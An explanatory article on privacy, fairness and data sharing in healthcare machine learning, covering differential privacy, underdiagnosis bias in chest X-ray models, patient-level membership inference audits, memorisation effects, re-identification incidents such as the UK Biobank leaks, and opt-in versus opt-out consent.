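# Privacy, fairness and data sharing in machine learning for healthcare

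## Privacy, fairness and data sharing: the terms and the four links between them

Machine learning in healthcare means fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients so that it can help with new patients, for instance by estimating from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have pneumonia. Hospitals collected those records to treat people. Training a model on them is a secondary use, meaning a use of care records for something other than care.

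That secondary use raises three ethical demands. The people in the records have a claim to privacy, the model should work about equally well for different groups of patients, and somebody has to share enough records to train a good model. These demands are hard to treat separately because a hospital or ethics board that tightens the protection of a dataset may also change who contributes to it and how much a model can learn about those who do.

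### How a diagnostic model learns from patient records

In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly typical diagnostic model at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Their dataset contained 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients. Radiologists had labelled every image by hand for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained the model on 153,502 images and set aside the other 39,809 for testing, with no patient's images in both sets.

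During training, a neural network, here with 4.9 million adjustable numbers, takes in a small batch of images and outputs a probability for each of eight findings. The training program compares these probabilities with the radiologists' labels and calculates a gradient for each image, which gives the direction to move every adjustable number to reduce the error. The program averages the gradients over the batch, moves the numbers a small step, and repeats this with the next batch. A type of patient with few images adds little to these averages, so the model adjusts less to that type.

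Most of the information in the 4.9 million numbers is general, such as how fluid around a lung looks on an X-ray, but some is specific to individual training records. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data than about new ones, and an attacker can exploit that small difference.

Both the patient whom a record describes and the institution that holds it have a stake in such a dataset, and "data owner" can refer to either. The term does not imply legal ownership. The rules determine which owner decides how a record is used. Under opt-in, an institution may use a record only if the patient agrees; under opt-out, it may do so unless the patient objects. The Aachen team collected its images retrospectively, from past care, and in such projects the institution often decides in practice.

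### Privacy and data sharing

"Privacy" can mean having a say in what happens to one's data or limiting what others can learn from it. Technical protection addresses only the second meaning. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for engineers, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) warn that differential privacy, the leading mathematical method, covers anonymisation but not consent, transparency or restrictions on access to raw data. A hospital could therefore apply it correctly to records it had no right to use.

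De-identification, the oldest protection, removes or alters names and other details so that a record no longer points directly to a person. Re-identification undoes this by linking the record back to its patient. A trained model also carries traces of its training data, so an outsider may be able to learn about a patient without the records. In a membership inference attack, the outsider uses a model's outputs to tell whether a given person's data went into training. The harm depends on the dataset. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who can show that a person is in its training data learns that the person has cancer. By contrast, membership in a dataset drawn from the general population may reveal almost nothing.

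Data sharing covers several arrangements. A hospital can release de-identified records to outside researchers, as Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston does with MIMIC, a database covering more than 50,000 intensive care admissions. Users sign an agreement that requires them, among other things, to publish their code. In federated learning, several institutions train one model together while each keeps its own records. An institution can instead share only a trained model, or synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. All of these arrangements still carry some risk of exposing patient data. Knolle and colleagues note, for example, that federated learning does not protect against attacks on the finished model.

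### Fairness, and why it matters who is in the data

*Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) describes fairness broadly as the equitable distribution of resources, opportunities and outcomes among patient populations. Judging a model requires a narrower, measurable meaning. This is the performance gap, the difference in a model's accuracy or error rate between groups of patients.

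The best-known measurement of such gaps comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large American datasets, separately and combined (707,626 images), and measured how often each model labelled an ill patient healthy. They chose this error because it may leave a patient waiting longer for a doctor or without treatment. In the Boston dataset, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups.

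A model can fail a group that is underrepresented, meaning that the group has few records in the training data, but it can also fail a group that is well represented. Ueda and colleagues use the term minority bias for cases where a dataset holds too few members of a group for a model to learn reliable patterns. They cite heart-risk calculators that developers built mainly on data from men and that misjudge risk in women. Some of the Boston figures fit this explanation, since Hispanic patients supplied 6.4% of the images and Medicaid patients 9.0%. But women supplied 47.8%, and the models still missed more disease in them.

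Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point to the labels as another likely source. Software had extracted them from doctors' reports, and doctors already underdiagnose some of these same groups. Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, which would be odd if the models were simply less certain about them. Adding more records of the same kind would not correct faulty labels.

The pattern was not universal either. In the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, whose hospital admits patients selectively for research, men and patients over 80 fared worst, though the rate for the over-80s was based on a very small sample. The results also depended heavily on which error was measured, so a committee that asks for "fair" performance has to specify the error it means. When the researchers instead measured how often a "healthy" verdict was wrong, the gap tended to favour women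 over men and younger patients over older ones, because illness is less common among the young.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports rather than disease labels. On 666 images that three board-certified radiologists had also assessed, the model matched or beat the radiologists in overall accuracy on three findings, but its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did. In the Boston data, the rate of missed disease was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The two groups have similar numbers of images there (25,350 and 29,209), so a shortage of images is again a poor explanation.

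Patients in poorer countries are rarely represented in clinical AI data. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, a paper on medical data in those countries, cites a 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies in which 71% of the datasets came from ten high-income countries, including 41% from the United States. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed models already in clinical use. Of the patient cohorts in that review, 95.1% came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none came from a low-income country. When tested in their home setting, the models averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for clinicians. In other settings, the models averaged 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that chance could explain. These averages mix different models and diseases, so they do not isolate the effect of moving one model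 abroad. They do suggest that good results in one setting are weak evidence of how well a model will work in another.

### Differential privacy and what ε promises

De-identification offers no measure of how much risk remains. Differential privacy does. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one record's presence in a dataset can change what an institution releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a single additional record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as an entire training run, and let S be any set of possible results. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

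$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set δ at six in a million, roughly one divided by the number of training images. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

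To meet the condition, engineers cap the size of each image's gradient during training, so that no single image can change the model much. They then add random noise to the average of the capped gradients before using it to update the model.

What a given ε promises is easier to grasp as a limit on suspicion. Suppose an observer believes, with probability p, that a certain patient is in the dataset. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, show that with δ at zero the observer's belief after seeing the release cannot exceed

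$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

Putting numbers into the formula gives these ceilings:

| Belief before the release | Highest belief after, ε = 1 | Highest belief after, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 75% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of at most about 2.7, so a suspicion can become somewhat stronger. At ε = 8, the limit is about 2,980, which is enough to take an observer from a one-in-a-hundred guess to near certainty. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) recommends using odds to explain the guarantee to prospective participants, who could hear, for example, that joining a study might triple the odds of someone compromising their record.

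These ceilings assume the worst case, an observer who already knows the target's details and every other record in the dataset. Real attackers usually know less, which is why engineers accept values of ε that look alarming in the table. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, repeats a grading from Ponomareva and colleagues in which ε up to 1 is strong, ε up to 10 is reasonable, and above 10 the formal guarantee means little by itself. An ε of 8 is therefore "reasonable" even though its ceiling is 99.97%, and a board that approves it is relying mostly on evidence about how actual attacks perform, and only a little on the formula.

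Three details decide what the number covers in practice.

- The protected unit may be a record or a patient. The guarantee for the Aachen X-rays was per image, and the average patient had more than four. In the worst case ε multiplies by the number of a patient's records, so four images at ε = 8 leave that patient with a guarantee of only 32.
- Releases add up. Two models from the same records, each at ε = 1, together spend a budget of 2.
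- The guarantee concerns the release alone. It does nothing for records on a server that a hacker breaks into, and it does not stop anyone from applying general findings to a person. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about every smoker, including those who never took part.

### The four links

Privacy and fairness are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. A model that encodes a patient's age, sex and race could both single that patient out and make biased predictions, so Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested whether removing demographic information from chest X-ray models would help with both. How strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics barely predicted how exposed that patient was to a membership inference attack. Erasing most of this information narrowed the age gaps in underdiagnosis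 but left the exposure unchanged. An institution therefore has to measure exposure and fairness separately. Privacy protection and fairness can still affect each other indirectly, and four of these links matter to someone who sets the rules for a dataset.

Stronger privacy protection may make patients and institutions more willing to contribute data, which would make datasets larger and more diverse. Papers on private training often assume this. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues write that differential privacy can enable larger datasets "through incentivizing data sharing", but their experiments measured accuracy and fairness, not willingness to share. In an interview for Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle raised the concern that hospitals' slow uptake of privacy-protecting methods could undermine patients' confidence in sharing.

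This link holds only if fear of exposure is what keeps patients and institutions from sharing data. A smaller ε does not address a patient's objection to a company profiting from her scans or a hospital's lack of staff to prepare its files. Those who hold back must also hear about the protection and believe in it. For fairness to improve, the new contributors must come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. If well-represented patients respond most, the dataset becomes larger but more imbalanced.

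Privacy protection may also remove information about small groups. Slides on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, warn that noise has a bigger impact on them. At ε = 0.1, the standard method for publishing a count adds an error of about 10 on average, which is negligible for a group of 20,000 patients but equals half of a group of 20. Training a model is more complicated than counting, but there too the noise does not shrink because a group is small. Cruder methods can have a similar effect, such as merging rare diagnoses into "other" or deleting a sensitive attribute, a field such as race or disability that requires special care for legal or ethical reasons. Deleting the field can also hide harm to the groups it identifies. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could compare racial groups in only one of their three datasets, because the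 other two, as they used them, recorded only age and sex.

Whether a small group loses out depends on where the model learns about that group. Blurring a few records may do little harm if the disease looks much the same in everyone, or if the model has already trained on a large public dataset. The performance gap widens only if accuracy falls more for the small group than for the rest. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found largely no added discrimination at ε near 8, but problems appeared at stricter settings. A hospital that lowers ε to attract contributors therefore also moves towards the range where small groups are most at risk, and the gain in records has to outweigh that risk.

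Rules on consent and access shape the dataset before anyone adds noise to it. When an institution uses only the records of patients who agreed, it leaves out those who refused and those who never answered. If these patients differ from those who agreed, the resulting distortion is called consent bias. Access rules affect whole institutions and countries. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) argue in *Global healthcare fairness* that tighter limits on public health datasets would raise the barriers for poorer countries and worsen the existing bias towards rich ones.

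This link requires that the missing people differ in something that affects the model, such as how their disease presents or which scanner their clinic owns. It also requires that the rule is what keeps them out of the data. A clinic with no electronic records, for example, would be missing under any law. Seastedt and colleagues searched the literature and the news for cases of re-identification. They found few, and none of the cases in the news involved health data. This is evidence about the danger of sharing, but it doesn't show whether regulation or poverty does more to exclude the countries they have in mind.

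Finally, privacy risk may fall unequally. Knolle and colleagues found that groups with few records in a dataset often had more than their share of the most exposed records. This is an injustice only if an attacker could plausibly already hold some of the patient's data, and if learning that the patient is in the dataset would reveal something they want to keep private. Where both are true, an average risk for the whole dataset will mislead a board about the people it most needs to protect. Knolle and colleagues also suggest there could be a vicious cycle, in which minority patients lose trust in medical AI, contribute less data, and so become scarcer in the next dataset. This is still a conjecture, because they measured exposure and not trust, and it depends on the same unproven connection between privacy protection and patients' willingness to share data.

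## Measuring which patients a trained model exposes

A board can act on unequal privacy risk only if someone has measured the risk to each patient. Most audits of medical models have produced a single figure for the whole dataset, which can look safe even when a few patients are almost completely exposed.

### How membership inference works

Suppose an outsider has a patient's chest X-ray and wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on it. He submits the X-ray as any other user would and looks at how confident the prediction is. Models are slightly more confident about records they were trained on, so high confidence is evidence that the X-ray was in the training data. This evidence is weak on its own because some X-rays are easy, and any competent model will be confident about them. The outsider therefore has to estimate how confident the model would be if it had been trained on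 this X-ray and how confident if it hadn't, then judge which estimate better matches the confidence he observed.

An auditor is better placed, since she has the training data and can create both situations. Knolle and colleagues did this for seven clinical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that 100 models had any given record in their training data and 100 did not. They then compared the two sets of confidence values for each record, using a measure called AUC:

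$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence values (on a log-odds scale) for models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. An attacker can only guess at an AUC of 0.5 and is always right at 1. If the two standard deviations are equal, a gap of one standard deviation between the means gives an AUC of 0.76, and a gap of 2.3 standard deviations gives 0.95.

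Most patients contribute several records, and an attacker who can tell that one of them was in the training data knows that the patient's data was used. Knolle and colleagues therefore gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records. This inflates scores slightly, because the highest of several values is likely to be one that chance has raised. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the AUC for that record has a standard error of about 0.04. A woman with 18 mammograms, about the average in one of the datasets, would score around 0.57 even if the models had retained nothing about her. Scores slightly above 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of exposure, but chance cannot produce a score of 0.95.

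The data also has to be split into random halves by patient rather than by record. In early experiments, the researchers split it by record, which led them to underestimate the risk for patients with several similar records. A model trained on one of a patient's X-rays may be more confident about the others too, which makes the comparison less clear.

### What an average hides

The seven datasets included two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. Overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely, makes membership easier to detect, so the researchers took precautions against it. Across all records, attacks on these models did little better than guessing. Yet every dataset contained a small number of highly exposed patients, and for some patients the attack succeeded almost every time.

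Averaging explains part of the discrepancy. If ten patients out of 10,000 have a score of 0.99 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.5005. Pooling also contributes, because a standard audit ranks all records against each other. A model may be far more confident about a difficult X-ray than it would be if it hadn't trained on it, but still less confident than about an easy X-ray it never trained on. Pooled results can therefore miss a patient whose own record gives a clear signal that it was in the training data.

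Audits that report only pooled results are still common. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patient records. They used 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, half from its training data, and found an AUC of 0.54. They describe the leakage as limited but measurable, which is fair for the dataset as a whole, but a hospital could not tell from the pooled AUC whether any particular patient was safe.

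The attack requires few resources. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two openly available chest X-ray models, using only a third public model for comparison, and reached pooled AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These figures probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. The X-rays from outside each model's training data all came from a different hospital, so part of the success may come from telling the hospitals apart.

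The attacker needs data about the target, though not always a complete record. In the emergency dataset, some patients still had high scores when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

### Larger models exposed more patients

The researchers repeated the audit with increasingly large models on a dataset of 16,523 skin photographs. With the smallest model, no patient had a score of 0.95 or more. With the larger models, the share rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000 and finally 1 in 10. Diagnostic accuracy also improved greatly, so a hospital could have good reason to prefer the model that exposed the most people.

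For these figures, the researchers counted every photograph as a separate patient because the skin dataset has no patient identifiers. The last increase, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came when they used the same type of model with sharper photographs (128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64), so image detail seems to matter as well as model size. They also trained the large models with settings chosen for a small one, and better settings might have reduced the exposure.

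Exposure followed the same trend in chest X-rays from Stanford, but at a lower level. The largest models diagnosed these X-rays no better than smaller ones, so the additional exposure brought no diagnostic benefit. Knolle and colleagues recommend that developers check whether they need a larger model's performance before accepting the risk. Because exposure can rise with model size, auditing a small test version reveals little about the larger model that a hospital plans to release.

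### Which groups are among the most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared groups by taking the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset and checking whether each group's share of them matched its share of the whole dataset. The last column below converts their results into the chance that a record from a given group falls in this top 1%. If exposure were equal, that chance would be 1% for every group.

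| Dataset | Group | Records in the top 1%, compared with expectation | Chance for one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency records | Medicaid patients | +126% | 2.3% |
| Mammograms | Benign tumour finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| Mammograms | Finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |

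The mammogram results are the most striking because the researchers trained those models only to grade breast density and gave them no information about tumours. Most women in the dataset had unremarkable mammograms, so an image with a suspicious finding probably stood out because it looked different. Leaving a sensitive diagnosis out of the training labels therefore doesn't protect the patients who have it.

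Group size explains only part of the pattern. Most groups with a large excess of exposed records made up less than 20% of their dataset, but across all groups the correlation between size and exposure was weak to moderate. Some comparisons also mix several causes. For example, breast density differs between racial groups, so the racial differences in the mammogram data may be due to density.

The percentages are also relative. They show who is in the most exposed 1%, but even those records might be fairly safe in a dataset with little exposure overall. The comparison also counts records rather than patients, so a few patients with many exposed records could shift a group's result. To avoid both problems, a board should ask for the number of patients in each group who score above a fixed level, such as 0.95.

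Whether a high score matters depends on what membership in the training data reveals about a patient. A skin cancer clinic has more reason to worry about a moderate score than a national screening programme has to worry about a high one. Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, told Ruth Ntumba of Imperial College London that membership can also be sensitive when all the patients come from a single hospital. It is still unknown whether the same groups are more exposed to other kinds of attack.

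Deleting the most exposed records before training could protect a small group's privacy but make the model worse for that group. In the mammogram dataset, deleting the most exposed 1% would remove suspicious findings at almost 13 times the rate of other images. Knolle and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that models must fit unusual records closely to do well on unusual patients, and they expect a trade-off between privacy and performance, particularly for rare diseases.

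### When a contributor returns as a patient

Traces of individual records in a model can also harm patients when nobody attacks it. Hospitals often use models on the same population that supplied the training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the women it screens. Knolle, Menten and colleagues asked in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) whether training on a patient's old records changes the model's predictions when that patient comes back.

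The researchers used four datasets of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and emergency records, and divided each patient's records into earlier and later ones. They again trained 200 models per dataset, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, and then compared the models' predictions for the later records. For some later records, the predictions differed significantly depending on whether the model had trained on the patient's earlier records. Most of these differences were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. The effect faded over time, but the researchers still detected it in some electrocardiograms recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

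The shift was towards the patient's earlier state of health. If a woman contributed several normal electrocardiograms and later returns with a heart attack, a model trained on her old records may give the heart attack a lower probability than an otherwise identical model trained without them. Among the affected records, models trained on the patient's history missed significantly more new conditions than models trained without it. When the patient's health had not changed, training on that history inflated the models' accuracy. A hospital that tests a model on its own returning patients could therefore overestimate how well the model works, since most of those patients return with conditions they already had.

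The harm is still hypothetical, because the researchers simulated diagnoses with fixed cut-offs and no doctor reviewed the predictions. The number of additional missed diagnoses was modest, even though the researchers had selected records to include more new conditions than usual. They did not compare demographic groups, so it is unknown whether this harm also falls more heavily on small groups.

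De-identification makes the problem harder to fix because neither the clinic nor the patient can easily tell who contributed to the dataset, and so which returning patients a doctor should assess without the model. A list of contributors would solve this, but it would contain exactly the information that a membership inference attack is designed to reveal. If a training dataset covers nearly the whole population, excluding contributors would leave almost nobody for the model to help.

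Choosing a different type of model may be easier. In the emergency dataset, a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.04% for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. The random forest predicted outcomes only slightly better (an AUC of 0.834 against 0.825), so a hospital would lose little predictive performance by using logistic regression.

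### Protection for each record or for each patient

Differential privacy reduced both problems, but its effect depended on whether it protected records or patients. In their privacy audit, Knolle and colleagues trained models on electrocardiograms and mammograms with noise calibrated to protect each record. Patients' scores fell as ε decreased. At ε = 1, some patients still scored above the maximum that the guarantee allows for a single record, which was possible because they had contributed several. The researchers concluded that fully protecting everyone requires a guarantee for each patient.

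Knolle and colleagues tested such a guarantee in their memorisation experiments. When they protected each record separately, they still found altered predictions for returning patients at ε = 1. Protecting each patient instead left at most two affected later records in one electrocardiogram dataset and none in the other, even at ε = 1,000. The formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection at that level, so some of the benefit may come from keeping only each patient's most recent record, which cut one dataset from 475,512 records to 146,332. This also reduced accuracy, and better methods would keep more of the data. Even a guarantee for each patient can weaken if the database lists the same person under different identifiers.

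### Models that write records and notes

Some newer models generate text or whole sequences of medical events, so an outsider could try to make them produce a patient's diagnosis, not just test whether the patient was in the training data. An auditor can't treat a correct diagnosis as proof of a leak, because a good model should predict that HIV is likely when a patient's blood test points towards it, even if that patient wasn't in the training data.

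Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, developed six tests with this difficulty in mind. They ran the tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded hospital records from Boston that predicts how a patient's record will continue. When they entered only basic facts such as age, the model did not predict a sensitive diagnosis often enough to flag any patient. When they entered the first 50 codes of a patient's record, they flagged 23 patients for infectious diseases, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental illness.

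To distinguish leaks from sound inference, the team changed personal details and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. If a model predicts alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old but not for an otherwise identical 47-year-old, it has probably memorised an individual. In the two cases they present in detail, predictions were similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model relied on general patterns. They also tested patients with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the training data. Two of these cases seemed worrying, but the rare diagnosis they had entered, such as dependence on sedatives, already revealed the answer. These results are mildly reassuring evidence about one model. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group of similar patients from outside the training data.

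Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, included such a group, and their results are less comforting. They trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 doctors' notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. They then gave it varying amounts of information about a patient, had it write a note, and checked the note for six sensitive diagnoses. When the model was given public facts such as age, sex and occupation, its notes separated patients who had a condition from those who did not at close to chance level (average AUC 0.53). With the details of the patient's latest appointment, which a relative or a billing clerk might know, the AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the figures were only about 0.62 and 0.50, so most of the disclosure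 came from training.

The experiment was deliberately close to a worst case, because the notes still contained names and every patient had at least one of the sensitive diagnoses. The AUCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, which were about a third of the notes on average for abortion and HIV. When a note disclosed one of these two conditions, it was right at least 98% of the time, but about half of the test patients had the condition. HIV is rare among ordinary patients, so a larger share of such disclosures about them would be false. The team did not test de-identified notes, which should leak less.

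Ronaghi and colleagues also found that counting copied text exaggerates the danger. When given the appointment details, the model reproduced text from a patient's notes, but 36% of that text was standard wording such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. However, doctors' habit of pasting old notes into new ones repeats a patient's private details in the training data, which probably makes the model more likely to memorise them.

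### Laboratory attacks and real re-identifications

The probability that someone re-identifies a patient is the probability that anyone tries, multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Privacy audits measure only the probability of success. Evidence on whether anyone tries comes from known incidents, which involved datasets rather than trained models.

In the best-known case of re-identification, from the 1990s, a researcher found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous insurance database. She matched his date of birth, sex and postcode with a voter list that cost 20 dollars. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks on datasets of all kinds. Attacks on health data identified 34% of records on average, but the studies were small and the uncertainty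 ranged from 0 to 74%. The success rate was 0.013% for the only attacked health dataset that met a recognised de-identification standard.

That low figure comes from a single dataset, though it has often served as reassurance. A German-language review, *Re-identification potential of structured health data*, describes a public dataset that followed the American de-identification rules, but in which researchers could still identify almost half of the accident victims from newspaper reports. Both results are plausible, because re-identification depends on what else the attacker can find out. Few patients appear in the newspaper, and those who do are much easier to identify.

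Known attacks on patient data remain rare. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched publications up to November 2024 and found so few such attacks that they had to include attacks on other kinds of data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that researchers carried out most of the publicised attacks on health data to prove a point. Malicious attackers have little reason to publish. El Emam and colleagues mention an unconfirmed story about a banker who used loan applications to find his customers in a cancer registry. An attack on a model would be even harder to notice, because it can look like an ordinary request for a prediction.

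UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers. Researchers with approved access repeatedly posted participants' data online by accident, including one file that covered more than 400,000 people. In March 2026, the Guardian tested the risk with one volunteer's consent. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and the details of one major operation.

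UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that the volunteer had supplied these details herself and that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. Rocher and Morley answer in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that combinations of ordinary facts often single out one person, and that the Guardian's test proved this. The two positions are compatible, since Collins is describing what has happened so far. Rocher and Morley have the better argument about future risk, because friends, colleagues and employers often know when someone had a major operation, and UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal notices to get files taken down.

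A month later, de-identified participant data from three academic institutions appeared for sale on a Chinese website, according to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*. The site removed the listings, apparently before any sale. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) found that someone had taken the data off the secure research platform in breach of contract.

Far more patients lose their privacy in simpler ways. Behre and colleagues cite 725 breaches of American health data in 2023, affecting more than 133 million records. Between January and mid-November 2026, British health organisations told the ICO, the data protection regulator, about over 300 cases of unauthorised access, including some in which staff looked up people they knew (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). A hospital with weak access controls should probably fix those before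 it pays for an elaborate audit of its model. The audit becomes more urgent when a hospital plans to publish a model, because it cannot recall the copies if someone later develops a better attack.

### What an audit should report

Knolle and colleagues recommend reporting attack success for each person who contributed data, or for each record if a dataset has no patient identifiers. A useful audit for a hospital or ethics board would contain the following.

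- The number of patients above a fixed score, such as 0.95, in the dataset as a whole and in each group. These counts should come with the group's size, since three exposed patients out of 40 are a different matter from three out of 40,000.
- A description of what the simulated attacker knew, from public facts to a complete record, with results for each level.
- A statement of what membership would reveal about a patient in this particular dataset.
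- Results for the model that the hospital will actually release, at its full size and image resolution. If retraining it 200 times costs too much, the auditor can attack the finished model with a few comparison models and audit a smaller version patient by patient, as long as the report says which result belongs to which.
- For models that generate text, a comparison with similar patients from outside the training data, and separate figures for standard wording and private details.
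- If the developer used differential privacy, the value of ε and whether it protects a record or a patient.

Auditing small models takes a manageable amount of computation. Knolle and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their privacy audit would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, although they reduced the computation by shrinking most images to 64 by 64 pixels.

The clearest sign of a poor audit is a single AUC near 0.5 offered as proof that a model is safe. Comparing each group's average score is hardly better, because both measures can hide a handful of highly exposed patients. A board should also be wary if the auditor split the data by record when patients had several records, or tested only whether the model reproduces names. An audit that relies on the absence of known attacks has not examined the model.

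## Choosing between opt-in, opt-out and use without consent

Before an institution trains or audits a model, it has to decide whose records it may use. It can ask patients about each project (specific consent), ask them once about future research in general (broad consent), use the records of everyone who does not object (opt-out), or obtain permission to use records without asking patients (a waiver). The choice largely determines how many patients are in the dataset and also affects which patients are included, though less predictably.

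### What each option asks of the patient

Under specific consent, a patient reads about one project and decides whether to join it. This gives her the most control, since she can let a university use her scans for cancer research and refuse a company that wants the same scans. The GDPR, the European data protection law, defines consent as specific, freely given, informed and unambiguous. It also lets countries exempt research from the consent requirement, and their exemptions differ, as de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*.

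*Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* traces informed consent largely to the response to medical experiments that harmed or killed people who had not agreed to them. Training a model on existing records carries no such physical danger, so this history only partly supports specific consent. The paper also notes that consent forms can be so long and complicated that they protect the organisation instead of informing the patient. For a hospital, the main drawback of specific consent is that every new project needs a new request. A model for detecting pneumonia may later be adapted to detect cancer, and by then some of the patients will have moved or died.

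Broad consent avoids repeated requests because the patient agrees once to later projects within a stated scope. She can't know what those projects will be, so in practice she is trusting whoever approves them.

An opt-out requires even less. People with strong objections can still refuse, but only if they hear about the institution's plans and can find the form.

Under a waiver, an ethics board decides whether researchers can use patients' data without asking them. American boards may grant one if the research poses no more than minimal risk, if it could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and if participants can receive further information when appropriate (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026, *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*). The Dutch code of conduct for health research also allows use without consent when asking would produce a low or selective response that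 researchers could not correct, though patients can still object. A board may therefore have to judge the likely consent bias before deciding whether researchers must ask for consent.

Research ethics boards apply such tests very differently. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of children's charts that went to 34 boards, some of which required no consent while others required written consent.

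### Most of the missing patients never answered

Only one study in the review by de Man and colleagues directly compared opt-in with opt-out. Australian researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned each mother to opt-in or opt-out. Under opt-in, 21% agreed to take part, while under opt-out only 4% objected, leaving 96% in the study. About three in four mothers would therefore have done nothing under either rule, and so been excluded under opt-in but included under opt-out.

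Firm refusal is fairly rare in several other studies. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) report in *REPRESENT* that 6% refused when Geneva University Hospitals asked 44,819 patients for broad consent by post. *The impact of requiring patient authorization* (1998) reports that 3.6% of 15,997 patients at an American clinic refused. There are exceptions, such as a study of American family practices, cited in *Ethical issues in implementation research*, in which 25% refused. The choice between opt-in and opt-out is usually about what an institution may conclude when patients don't respond.

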